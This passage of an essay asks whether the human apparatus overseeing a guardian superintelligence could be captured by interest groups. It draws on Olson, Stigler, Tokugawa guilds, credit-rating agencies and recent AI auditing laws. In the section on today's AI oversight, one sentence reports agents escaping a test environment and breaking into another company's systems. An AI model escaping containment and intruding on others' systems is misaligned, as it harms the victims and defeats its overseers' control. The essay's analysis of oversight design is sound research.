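Under a guardian, the loss of outside rivals may matter more than the end of war, because many of the peaceful remedies also relied on outsiders.

| What cleared or weakened the groups | Case | Would it remain under a guardian? |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest | The Rhineland guilds | No |
| Fear of a stronger neighbour | Prussia after 1806 | No |
| Foreign trade or a larger jurisdiction | Meiji Japan; German banking in the 1990s | Only between regions, since the world as a whole has nothing to join |
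| A currency crisis | New Zealand in 1984 | Perhaps for a region, but not for the world |
| A freer example at home | American airlines | Yes, if the order allows local differences |
| A new technology | German tax advisers | Yes, unless the law requires the old method |

The model of group formation gives a rough estimate of how much upheavals and peaceful reforms limit the number of groups. Suppose again that two groups form each year, that 1 per cent dissolve, and that an upheaval comes every fifty years. This time, each upheaval removes only a quarter of the groups, which seems closer to the German experience than removing them all. Suppose also that a peaceful reform removes a quarter every twenty-five years. The long-run average is then about 80 groups. Without upheavals it rises only to 100, but if the reforms stop as well, it rises to 200.

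If upheaval clears away as few coalitions as it did in Germany, a guardian that ended only war would make little difference to their number. The danger is losing the pressures that made peaceful reform possible. The airline case is the most useful precedent because the pressure came from inside the country. Regulators had left a few routes outside their control, and travellers could see that those routes were cheaper. An oversight apparatus that licensed every auditor in the world under one set of rules would leave no outside auditors for comparison. Its reformers would have to rely on elections, public argument, or rules that made each office expire unless renewed.

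## What happens to orders that nobody challenges

The fifth premise is that a guardian superintelligence would end both upheaval and outside rivalry. Upheaval destroys organised groups, as the French conquest destroyed the Rhineland guilds. Under rivalry the groups survive, but a society that tolerates them loses trade, skilled people and perhaps territory to its rivals.

A country can be free of upheaval and still have rivals. Britain, Olson's main example, went nearly three centuries without a successful invasion or revolution, but throughout that time it competed with France, Germany or the United States. Its history shows at most what happens when upheaval stops. Evidence about what happens when rivalry stops has to come from the few societies that had no serious rivals.

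### Guilds under the Tokugawa peace

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns (1603–1868) is the closest long-lasting example of an unchallenged order. After the shogunate put down a rebellion in 1638, the country had no major war for more than two centuries, and the government allowed very little contact with foreigners. The example is imperfect because some 260 lords kept their own domains, laws and soldiers, and foreign ships off the coast began to worry officials in the late eighteenth century. But for most of the period nobody could overthrow the shogun.

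Merchant guilds called *kabunakama* multiplied during this peace. Okazaki's *The Role of the Merchant Coalition in Premodern Japanese Economic Development* (2001) describes the *kabu* as a business licence, usually a wooden card, which a merchant could inherit, pawn or sell. He needed the other members' approval to sell it, so the guild controlled who entered the trade.

Olson would expect groups to accumulate over such a long peace, but the number of these guilds also depended on what the shogunate wanted from them. In the early seventeenth century it banned private collusion among merchants and artisans. It began to relax this policy around the middle of the century, and in the early eighteenth century it promoted guilds to control prices and distribution. In the 1770s and 1780s it promoted them more actively, partly to tax them.

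The guilds were also useful. The shogun's courts gave lenders weak protection, and ten times between 1661 and 1843 the government announced in Edo (now Tokyo) that it would not hear lawsuits over ordinary debts. Merchants still traded on credit, and Okazaki argues that guild boycotts made this possible. A salt wholesalers' code of 1741 required every member to stop trading with a broker who cheated any one of them over the price. The silk weavers of Kiryu used the same threat in 1824 against subcontractors who stole yarn, and they kept a blacklist of dishonest employees.

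A simple example shows why the boycott worked and why it needed a monopoly. Suppose a broker earns 1 a year from each of twenty wholesalers, values a lasting income at five times its yearly amount, and can gain 10 by cheating one wholesaler. If only the victim stops dealing with him, he loses trade worth 5, so cheating is profitable. If all twenty stop, he loses 100, so it isn't. But if he can replace more than nine tenths of that trade with unlicensed dealers, he loses less than 10 and cheating is profitable again. The guild's monopoly, which let it overcharge customers, also made its punishments effective by limiting this outside trade.

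### The ban of 1841

By the 1830s the shogunate was in financial trouble. It collected its main tax in rice, and the price of rice stagnated while other prices rose. Officials blamed the guilds for the inflation, and in 1841 the chief minister, Mizuno Tadakuni, banned them. The unchallenged shogunate had thus dissolved the country's most important distributional coalitions by decree, without a war or a foreign rival.

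The results were not what he had hoped for. An Edo magistrate wrote in 1848 that credit had reportedly become hard to get and that prices had not fallen. His counterpart in Osaka reported disorganised trade and unstable prices. In Kyoto's silk-weaving district, the authorities complained that people who had entered the industry since the ban were selling shoddy cloth and damaging the district's reputation.

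Okazaki treated the ban as a natural experiment and compared the nine years before it with the nine years after. He measured the real money supply, which tracks economic activity if people hold a steady ratio of money to income. He also measured how closely prices in different places moved together, as they should if merchants can easily buy goods where they are cheap and sell them where they are expensive.

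| Measure | 1833–1841 | 1842–1850 |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly growth of the real money supply | +0.6 per cent | −2.3 per cent |
| Correlation between price levels in Edo and Osaka | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Average correlation of rice prices among 13 regions | 0.82 | 0.49 |

The correlation between rice prices fell in 70 of the 78 pairs of regions. A revised version of the study (Okazaki 2004), published in *Explorations in Economic History* in 2005, also concluded that markets worked less well without the guilds.

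The evidence is good but not decisive. A severe famine struck in 1836 and 1837, and a widespread shortage makes regional rice prices move together even when merchants do their job badly. Some of the fall in correlation may therefore reflect the end of the famine. Okazaki allowed for famine when he studied the money supply, but not when he compared prices. The shogunate also suspended debt lawsuits again in 1843, which would have hurt credit with or without guilds. Some of the officials who complained had relied on the guilds to help them control trade.

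The shogunate restored the guilds in 1851 on different terms. It did not reissue the wooden cards or collect the old tax, and it told guilds to admit anyone who asked unless they had an obvious reason to refuse. In principle, these terms removed much of the guilds' privilege but kept them useful for deterring cheating. A guild open to any honest trader can still expel a cheat, who will find few partners outside it if nearly everyone in the trade belongs. It is unclear whether the guilds worked that way, because Okazaki did not test how markets performed after 1851.

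A guardian's principals could face the same problem as Mizuno. A body that licenses auditors might charge too much and keep out competitors, but it might also hold the only reliable record of which auditors had falsified their results. Abolishing the body would end its privilege but also destroy that record.

Tokugawa Japan also fits poorly with the claim that coalitions slow a society down. Okazaki reports one estimate that the real money supply showed no trend from 1725 to about 1790 and then grew by 0.7 per cent a year. Growth therefore began after about 150 years of peace, soon after the guilds' most favoured period. The average correlation of rice prices among five regions also rose, from 0.57 in the late seventeenth century to 0.72 in the early nineteenth. Japan had nevertheless fallen far behind Europe in industrial technology by 1850. Olson's theory could explain that, but so could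 two centuries of isolation from the places where the new machines appeared.

### Whether states weaken with age

One country's history can't show what usually happens to old political orders. To look for a general pattern, *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) applies survival analysis to hundreds of premodern states. Doctors use this method to study how the risk of death changes with age. Here it estimates how likely a state that has lasted a given number of years is to end in the next year.

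Their main dataset contained 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and a second contained 291. In both, a state's yearly risk of ending rose for about two centuries and then levelled off. *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), a BBC article by members of the team, reports that the pattern remained when they left out dynasties, which often end in family disputes over the succession. They also used early and late estimates for dates that historians dispute.

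Suppose, as an invented example of this kind of ageing, that a state's yearly risk of ending climbs steadily from zero to 0.8 per cent over its first two centuries and then stays there. A new state would have an 82 per cent chance of surviving the next 100 years, compared with 45 per cent for a state that is already 200 years old. If states had the same average lifespan but did not age, the chance would be 63 per cent for both.

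Other researchers have found no ageing. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, studied about forty ancient empires and found that their risk of collapse did not depend on their age. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, reached the same conclusion with 168 empires. If risk rises with age, lifespans bunch together and their standard deviation falls below their average. In Ciliberti's data, the average was 298 years and the standard deviation was 310.

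That comparison is less damaging to the ageing theory than it looks, because two entries of around 2,000 years raise the standard deviation. Ciliberti's formal test also found no significant departure from a constant risk, but he estimated the average lifespan from the same data, which makes the test too lenient. The results also depend heavily on what counts as one state. He treated Rome and Byzantium as a single empire and each Chinese dynasty as a separate one.

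The way researchers choose states could also create some apparent ageing. The larger of the two datasets, described in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), includes only states whose institutions could function without a charismatic ruler. A kingdom that fell apart when its founder died might therefore be left out, which would make young states look safer than they were. This could explain a low risk in the first few decades, but probably not a rise that continues for two centuries.

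Even if states do age, we can learn little about coalitions from the study, because Scheffer and colleagues did not measure guilds or any other organised group. They suggested several possible causes, including environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions, which enrich an elite at everyone else's expense. Only the last is close to Olson's theory. The dataset does not record why each state ended, and Kemp notes that an "end" may be a complete collapse, a coup, or a change of political form such as Rome's move from republic to empire. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts the dataset, also offers a stricter version that counts only losses of sovereignty lasting more than 25 years. That version could still include healthy states that were conquered by stronger neighbours.

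The study also measures when states end, whereas Olson's theory is about how slowly they adapt, so evidence on how states recover from shocks would be more relevant. The BBC article describes two cases, the first farmers of Neolithic Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American south-west, whose populations recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks shortly before they collapsed. As far as anyone knows, neither had anything like a merchant guild, so a society may become less resilient even without Olson's coalitions.

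Internal causes probably still matter. The archaeologist Tim Kohler, a co-author of the study, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other catastrophes are often just triggers, and that their effect depends on a society's internal condition. His colleague Tim Lenton adds that some societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves.

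*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* uses a computer simulation of Old World history. About 30 per cent of the simulated states ended in an internal crisis, which came when the population had grown and there were too few elite positions to go round. Growing neighbours annexed the rest. The largest empires had few neighbours strong enough to invade them, yet all of them ended in internal crisis. These crises are built into the simulation, so it is not independent evidence that they happen. It does show that, if they do, outgrowing its rivals would not make an empire permanent. A guardian might make one permanent, because it could also stop the internal collapse.

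### Whether outside threats keep governments honest

Some political scientists argue that outside danger makes governments stand up to vested interests. Mark Zachary Taylor, in *The Politics of Innovation* (2016), calls his version "creative insecurity". New technology creates losers at home, and they lobby to slow it down. A government gives in to them when it worries more about domestic conflicts than foreign threats. When foreign threats worry it more, it backs innovation anyway, because it needs modern weapons or exports to pay for imported food and fuel. Israel and Taiwan are among his examples.

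Richard Doner, Bryan Ritchie and Dan Slater made a related argument in *Systemic Vulnerability and the Origins of Developmental States* (2005), which compared South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore with Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand. Leaders in the first three faced serious external threats, had few natural resources to sell, and needed to keep a restless population content. They could pay for defence and rising living standards only by making their economies more productive, so they built capable institutions. Leaders in the other four faced less pressure and built weaker institutions.

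The Philippines is especially relevant because it had a protector. American bases helped to secure the country until the early 1990s, and a few wealthy families kept much of their economic power. The United States also protected South Korea, but the Koreans could count on it less, which was part of the difference. In 1971 Washington withdrew one of its two divisions there, and two years later the Korean government launched a costly drive to build up heavy industry. If doubts about a protector encourage reform, societies under a guardian that nobody doubted would lack that reason to reform.

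The share condition helps to explain how a threat of conquest could deter a group from taking a privilege. The group in the earlier example has 1 per cent of a national income of 1,000 and gains 2 from a privilege that costs society 100. It bears 1 of that loss, so without a rival it comes out 1 ahead. If society's loss also raises the risk of conquest by 15 percentage points, and conquest would cost the group its whole income of 10, the group expects to lose another 1.5. That would leave it 0.5 worse off, so it refuses the privilege.

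But most privileges are much smaller. One that costs society 4 would raise the risk of conquest proportionally, by only 0.6 points, and the group would still gain about 1.9. A hundred such privileges could ruin the country, yet no single group would have reason to give up its own. A ruler who would lose everything in a conquest has far more reason to stop them all. Outside threats should therefore restrain rulers much more than they restrain lobbies, and under a guardian the absence of rivals would mainly affect how hard the principals tried to restrain the groups around them.

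Taylor's argument has plenty of counterexamples. Pakistan has lived with a much larger hostile neighbour since 1947 without becoming a leader in technology. China lost a war to Britain in 1842, but its government reformed slowly and lost several more wars. Taylor can answer that domestic conflicts outweighed foreign threats in such countries. That may be true, but unless someone measures both before looking at the result, the same answer could explain away almost any counterexample.

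Safe countries sometimes reform as well. In 1883 the United States, which faced no foreign threat, began to replace party patronage with competitive examinations for federal jobs. Campaigners had wanted the change for years, and Congress acted after a disappointed office-seeker murdered President Garfield. So a threat seems to be one motive for reform among several, and it appears to work best where rulers have no easier way to survive.

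### Hanson's question about rot

The economist Robin Hanson applied a similar worry to the whole world in *Will World Government Rot?*. He observed that countries' policies on matters such as medicine, finance and nuclear power were already converging, because officials did not like to stray far from a global consensus. He listed greater freedom to seek rents, as outside competition weakens, among the known costs of larger-scale government. He suggested that decay might be a further cost, since some systems decay with age and a world government might be one of them.

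Software is his clearest example. Programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, and each change tends to make parts that were once separate depend on one another. Even with no lobby involved, later changes take more work, until the owners replace the program with a new one. A system of a hundred parts has 4,950 possible links between pairs. If its designers group the parts into ten modules of ten and allow one link between each pair of modules, at most 495 remain. Even if everybody in an oversight apparatus worked selflessly, it could become rigid in the same way as each new rule referred to older ones.

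According to Hanson, law also grows more tangled, but rulers can sometimes simplify it. In the sixth century the emperor Justinian had lawyers reorganise Roman law, and by his own account they cut three million lines of legal writing to 150,000. Like Mizuno's decree, this reform came from the top and needed no conquest. Such reforms are rare, though, and Napoleon's armies later spread a code that drew on Justinian's.

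Firms are a more encouraging comparison. Hanson cites research which found that a company's risk of dying does not depend on its age, although older companies grow more slowly. An industry with many firms can keep improving because new ones replace the old, while an industry with only a few tends to innovate less. Similarly, every organism ages and dies, but life as a whole keeps adapting. On this view, whether a system keeps adapting depends on whether its parts can fail and make room for others without bringing down the whole. A world government has no outside competitor to replace it, but the offices within it could still compete and close.

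Hanson asked which of these things a world government would resemble and whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough, but he did not claim to know. His comparisons are useful mainly for suggesting mechanisms, because a government, unlike a computer program, has elections, courts and critics.

In *A Brief Chat on World Government*, a transcript posted on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that large organisations drift towards dysfunction and that only competition keeps them working. A commenter replies that the American government would hardly change if no other country could compete with it. He argues that its officials do not avoid corruption for fear of being outcompeted militarily, so the forces that keep it stable must be internal, and that democratic politics could also keep a world government stable.

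The transcript's author answers that without foreign rivals the American states would have less reason to cooperate and more reason to take what they could from one another, and he expects the country would eventually break up. He may be right about unity, but this does not show that internal politics fails to control corruption. The civil service reform of 1883 suggests that it sometimes succeeds, though that reform depended on voters, newspapers and a rival party that could win office. Most of an apparatus for overseeing a guardian would be technical and remote from ordinary voters, so its founders could not assume that the same pressures would control corruption there.

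### A protector that does not need its society

In all of these cases, the protector depended on the people it protected. The shogunate relied on rice taxes, so Mizuno had a reason to act when price changes hurt its budget. Its lords also needed to borrow. *Debt, Merchants, and the State in Early Modern Japan*, a conference paper, argues that merchant lenders could band together to punish lords who did not repay them, which would have made it hard to attack merchants for long.

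The same dependence eventually ended the regime. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, and the western domains, which had kept their own armies throughout the peace, led the overthrow of the shogunate in 1868. The new government abolished the guilds within a few years. The shoguns had suppressed challenges for two and a half centuries, but they could no longer do so after their government had fallen behind its rivals.

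A guardian would not grow weaker when the institutions around it did. It would presumably need no taxes or loans from them, and it need not age as a dynasty does, although whether AI-run institutions can avoid decay is a separate question. Because a guardian would have no reason to sell monopolies for revenue, as the shogunate did in the 1770s, one source of coalitions would disappear. But so would the budget crisis that made the shogunate realize something was wrong, and the eventual collapse that ended its guilds. One participant in the LessWrong conversation says that incompetent governments decline until they are too weak to survive two crises at once. With a guardian to handle the crises, an incompetent oversight apparatus could last indefinitely.

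## What there would be to capture in the oversight of a guardian

The sixth premise is that a guardian's overseers would have a good deal to give. If they had nothing to give, nobody would bother to capture the oversight apparatus. By the share condition, a small group gains from almost any privilege it can win, however much it harms the world. So the premise depends on which benefits the overseers could hand out and whether a group could keep them to itself.

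### Why groups prefer a barrier to a cheque

The best-known account of what organised groups want from a government is the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation*, published in 1971. Stigler took from Olson the idea that a compact group of producers organises more successfully than its customers, as ProMarket (2021) notes. He argued that such producers might ask the government for money, a barrier against new competitors, measures that hurt substitutes for their product, or help in fixing prices.

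Stigler thought that industries with political power usually prefer a barrier to entry over cash. His main example was the American quota on imported oil. By his figures, it cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, although the refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But a cash subsidy would have attracted new refineries, and each would have claimed a share. Olson explained wasteful privileges by the need to hide them from voters, whereas Stigler's explanation works even if voters are fully informed, because the group chooses a benefit it won't have to share with newcomers.

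A barrier can also look like a safety measure. Heavy trucks damage roads, and by the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. But although a load does the same damage however many stations a truck serves, Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for trucks that served one railway station and only 7,000 pounds for those that competed with the railways by serving two or more.

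Stigler claimed that industries acquire most regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A ProMarket retrospective lists this overclaiming as the first weakness of his article. The economist Sam Peltzman's milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), fits safety rules better. A rule can be worth having and still favour large incumbents. For example, proving that a new drug is safe takes a smaller share of a big company's income than of a small one's.

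Stigler also studied which occupations obtain licences, though his statistics were weak. American vets, whose customers were mostly livestock farmers, got licensing later in states with more livestock, presumably because the farmers resisted it. The auditors of today's AI companies also have a few well-organised customers, but a guardian's auditors would work for the general public, which is not organised in that way. Stigler also observed that an occupation gains little by restricting entry in one part of a larger market, because employers can recruit elsewhere, which they could not do if the oversight apparatus were worldwide.

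### Five benefits

The table lists the main benefits that an oversight apparatus might control. It is an inference from the scenario.

| Benefit | Who gains | Who pays | Can a group keep the gain to itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts and budgets | Staff and contractors | Taxpayers | Yes |
| Exclusive licences to audit | Licensed auditors | Whoever has to fund the audits | Yes, if the law limits entry |
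| Early or private access to the guardian's advice | The first people to hear it | The people who trade or bargain with them | Yes, until somebody publishes it |
| The power to define a threat | Firms whose rivals make the "dangerous" product | The rivals and their customers | Partly, since every surviving producer gains |
| Permission to use restricted technologies | Permit holders | Their customers, and people without permits | Yes, if permits are scarce and free |

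The most ordinary things to capture would be posts and budgets, and the people who hold them can reach the overseers without a lobbyist. Zupan (2017) argued in *Inside Job* that officials and public employees also use government for their own benefit, although most writers blame outside interests for national decline. The first coalition to form around a guardian might therefore be the staff who inspect it.

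Private access to the guardian's advice would be a more unusual privilege. Suppose the guardian tells a council that a certain port will flood within ten years. A member who hears a month before everyone else can sell a warehouse there to an uninformed buyer. The sale only shifts the loss to the buyer. The council could remove this rent by having the guardian tell everyone at once. But some advice would be dangerous to publish, such as a warning about a weakness in a city's water supply, and people who profit from secrets would have a reason to classify more advice as dangerous.

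The power to define a threat could be worth more to an industry than any tariff. If a council declared desktop gene synthesisers too dangerous to own, the makers of large, supervised machines would take over the whole market. The danger might also be real, and outsiders would struggle to tell because the evidence might be dangerous to release.

A government can keep the value of scarce permits for the public by auctioning them, but the American government gave its oil quotas away. Stigler reported that in 1959 the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily intake, while the largest received 3.8 per cent. He attributed the difference to the extra political influence of small firms.

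A guardian might make everybody so rich that few people would lobby for a salary or a licence fee. But people might still lobby for things that stay scarce however rich they become, such as land in a favoured place or a say in what the guardian does.

### A guardian that blocks and a guardian that allocates

How much interest groups could capture depends mostly on the guardian's job. Suppose it prevents wars, engineered plagues and similar disasters, and leaves everything else alone, like the almost undetectable machine that Bostrom imagined. Its overseers would control some posts, some audit licences and a little secret advice. The ten thousand auditors in the earlier example would together earn only a millionth of the world's income.

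Suppose the guardian also decides who may use powerful technologies, and that a twentieth of world output depends on its permits. If scarcity lets the permit holders keep an extra tenth of that output's value, they gain half a per cent of the world's income. That is 5,000 times the auditors' total pay, so many more people would find it worthwhile to organise.

A weak point of the simpler design is its list of catastrophes, because adding a product to the list bans it everywhere. A company that could not ask this guardian for a licence could still ask the overseers to declare its rival's product a danger. A guardian that began by blocking disasters might then end up deciding who sells what. The founders could require a very large majority for any addition, but this would delay action against a real, new danger.

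A design that leaves less to capture is not always better. Some technologies might be very useful if handled carefully but disastrous otherwise. Banning them would waste their benefits and letting anyone use them would be reckless, which leaves some kind of permit.

### How a safety measure becomes a protected income

Suppose the guardian issues 10,000 findings a year that some activity is too risky to continue. The founders require an accredited human to check the reasoning behind each finding and countersign it before anyone may act on it. This is a sound rule to want, because the guardian could be wrong and a person whose factory has to close deserves a human who will answer for the decision.

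Each check takes 40 hours, so a signer who works 1,600 hours a year can handle 40 findings, and the system needs 250 signers. At a fee of $2,500 per finding, each signer earns $100,000 a year and the system costs $25 million a year.

The signers form an association. It insures members against lawsuits, which gives them a reason to join, and circulates notes on the errors they have found, which makes them better at the job. At this point the association is mainly productive.

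Some years later, new software lets a signer do an equally good check in four hours. Twenty-five people could now do all the work for $2.5 million. The association warns against haste, and the council agrees to keep the fee at $2,500. The signers receive $22.5 million a year more than a competitive market would pay them, or $90,000 each. The cost is less than a quarter of a cent for each of ten billion people, so nobody campaigns against it.

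But a fee of $2,500 for four hours' work attracts applicants. If the number of signers rose to 2,500, each one's share of the extra money would fall from $90,000 to $9,000. To prevent this, as Stigler would have predicted, the signers propose that every candidate first serve two years as an apprentice to an existing signer, and then they take very few apprentices.

Olson argued in his Implication 8 that once a distributional coalition is large enough to succeed, it becomes exclusive and tries to limit the diversity of incomes and values among its members. It excludes people because each unneeded member reduces the other members' share of the gain. It prefers similar people because they agree more easily on what to ask for. His examples include aristocracies that married only within their own ranks.

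In most trades, exclusiveness mainly harms customers and the people kept out, but among the signers it would also make the check less reliable. Suppose the council requires a second signature on the most serious findings, and each signer misses one flaw in ten. If the two signers' mistakes are unrelated, a flaw gets past both one time in a hundred. If they trained under the same masters and miss all the same flaws, it gets past both one time in ten, so the second signer adds a fee but catches no additional flaws.

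The new requirement also means that someone must decide which findings are grave. The council writes a definition, businesses arrange their affairs to get the classification that suits them, and the council adds clauses to stop them. Lawyers who have learned the clauses then have a reason to oppose simplifying them. This is Olson's Implication 9, that accumulating coalitions make regulation more complex and enlarge the role of government. He added that they change the direction of social evolution, by which he partly meant that they change which abilities a society rewards. After thirty years, a clever graduate might earn more by mastering the definition of "grave" than by learning to examine the guardian.

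Delays do more damage than the fees. Suppose the council also limits each signer to 40 findings a year, to protect quality. With 250 signers, the system can approve at most 10,000 findings a year. If the guardian starts to produce 11,000 a year, the queue grows by 1,000 every year, and the dangers described in those findings continue while they wait for approval.

Eventually someone proposes to abolish the rule, because signers who once caught a dozen errors a year now catch one in a decade. The signers reply that a single corrupted finding could do more harm than centuries of fees. They might be right, but the low count can't show whether they are, since either a reliable guardian or inattentive signers would produce it. The council could learn more by planting flawed findings among the real ones and counting how many the signers catch. The test would show how much of the rule is useful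 and how much only protects the signers' income, so the association might object to it.

### Credit-rating agencies, from 1975 to the present

Credit-rating agencies are a real example of private firms with an official role in judging risk. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. American bank regulators began making some use of ratings in the 1930s. By 1975, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch had been grading bonds for decades. That year the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings. The SEC worried that a bogus agency might sell high grades to anyone, so it counted only the ratings of "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations".

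The SEC accepted the three established agencies at once. It did not define the new term, and its staff looked mainly at whether the market already recognised an applicant. New firms struggled to show this because many investors wanted only ratings that the SEC accepted. The SEC had accepted four more firms by the early 1990s, but mergers had brought the total back to three by 2000.

Meanwhile regulators used the ratings in more rules, including those on what money market funds could buy. A company that wanted to sell bonds widely therefore needed a rating, whether or not the rating gave investors new information. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy described the agencies as selling "regulatory licences". From 1982 an SEC rule also shielded them from a legal liability that other experts face for errors in documents accompanying a sale of securities. In 2000, when the SEC barred companies from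 giving important news to favoured investors first, it exempted disclosures to the rating agencies. This gave the agencies private access to information, much like the council member's warning about the port.

The rating agencies had charged borrowers instead of investors since the early 1970s, so in the 2000s a bank packaging mortgages into bonds could choose the most lenient agency. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to about thirty mortgage securities every working day and later downgraded 83 per cent of them.

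The official privilege was only part of the cause. Borrowers had begun to pay for ratings before 1975, and many investors who were free to ignore the ratings trusted them anyway. But because of the privilege, regulated investors needed the ratings even if they doubted them, so a poor reputation harmed the agencies less.

Congress had already eased entry in 2006, when it replaced the SEC's informal recognition with a registration system. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules, ended the shield from liability and the exemption for private disclosures, and created an SEC office to inspect the agencies every year.

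The change in liability lasted only a few days in practice. The agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings in offering documents, and because SEC rules required those ratings for many asset-backed bonds, new issues stopped. The SEC then waived the requirement, at first for six months and later indefinitely. Another proposal would have had a board assign agencies to issuers, so that banks could no longer shop around. The Senate passed it, but the final act required only a study, and the SEC never adopted such a system. Regulators did remove ratings from federal rules, but slowly. The SEC took them out of the 1975 capital rule at the end of 2013 and was still removing them from another rule in 2023.

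The three big agencies have nevertheless kept about 95 per cent of outstanding ratings. State insurance regulators and many private contracts still rely on ratings, and the Federal Reserve used the major agencies' grades to help decide which companies' bonds it could buy in 2020. Some of this persistence probably reflects real value to investors, who find a single familiar scale convenient. Still, the agencies kept most of their market after a major failure and a law written partly to reduce their role. The reform that did succeed came only after a financial crisis had discredited them, and a guardian might prevent such crises.

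### The interests around AI oversight today

Interest groups have already organised to influence the rules for AI. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, found that 774 organisations had lobbyists working on AI issues in Washington in 2025, more than five times as many as in 2020. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* reports the analysis and notes that these organisations include hospitals, insurers and weapons makers, so the count measures interest in AI much more than interest in overseeing it.

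Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent a record amount on federal lobbying between July and September 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, although Nvidia used a different accounting method. OpenAI lobbied on the oversight of AI safety and assessments of its most advanced models, among other subjects, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). The companies may have spent this much partly because the government can decide what counts as a threat. In June it had halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, and PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) lists federal rules on releasing new models among the lobbyists' main concerns.

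Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But the industry is divided, and in early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that lobbying figures don't show who got what they wanted, and the same is true of election spending.

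Two American states have now passed laws on AI auditing, and Illinois was the first to make audits compulsory. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 2028, AI developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

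California's governor signed two bills on 9 September. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", but it doesn't require anyone to undergo an audit. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) creates no commission, although an earlier draft proposed one with seven members and Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* still described one after the signing. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out the kinds of audit it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

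The public-interest case for such laws is strong. A developer knows far more about its system than its customers or neighbours do, and it has reasons to play down the faults. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill, gives an early example from the 1980s, when American Airlines supplied a booking system to other airlines. An audit showed that the system put American's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president defended the practice, and rules against it followed. Developers' own controls can also fail, as they did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A register also serves the public by giving people somewhere to report a dishonest auditor.

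Illinois also requires rather little. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes that the auditor checks only whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework, not whether the framework is any good.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported both Californian bills and the Illinois one. The Illinois threshold subjects companies like them to audits and exempts small ones. This is evidence against the motive a follower of Stigler might suspect, that the two companies want to raise costs for smaller rivals. They may want audits, or prefer one predictable standard to many. They may also benefit from a clause in SB 813 that makes an audit relevant, but not conclusive, evidence in lawsuits over harm from an AI system. Several technology trade associations opposed the Illinois law or SB 813, so the industry did not act as a single coalition.

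Auditors have a more direct stake. BABL AI, an auditing firm, testified for the 2025 version of AB 1405, and Eticas, which audits algorithms, supported SB 813. Both would benefit from the laws, but they also understand auditing, and a legislature that ignored everyone with a stake would hear from few experts.

Some details of AB 1405 resemble the early steps of the countersigning example. The 2025 version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version forbids this only while the auditor is taking part in the audit, though it also has a general rule against conflicts of interest. Licensed accountants also won a partial exemption from the reporting and independence rules, although their own licensing board has to investigate complaints against them. The fees could also keep out small firms, even if no one intended that. The state agency expected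 the 2025 version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If a hundred auditors registered and their fees had to cover all of it, each would pay at least $50,000 a year.

Neither state has yet created the whole privilege. Illinois makes developers buy audits but does not license the sellers, while California will restrict who may sell audits but does not make anyone buy them. A draft federal bill that two members of Congress published in June would combine the two by requiring large developers to retain a licensed verification organisation and have it report twice a year. That might well produce better audits than either state's law, but it would also give licensed auditors a guaranteed market, like the one rating agencies had after 1975.

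Auditors most resemble the rating agencies in how they are paid. SB 813 allows auditors to take money from the companies they assess, at market rates and on terms that do not depend on the result, and the Illinois rule is similar. But in Illinois the developer chooses the auditor, so an auditor who hopes to be rehired has an incentive to give the result the developer wants. Anthropic has proposed public or pooled funding for evaluators, which would make them less dependent on developers, but neither state's law provides it.

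## Whether a guardian or its principals would stop the coalitions

The seventh premise is that neither the guardian nor its principals would prevent the capture. In the countersigning example, 250 signers collect $22.5 million a year more than a competitive market would pay them. A superintelligence would almost certainly notice this, so the premise needs an explanation of why the guardian or its principals would leave the arrangement alone.

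### A ruler with a stake in everyone's output

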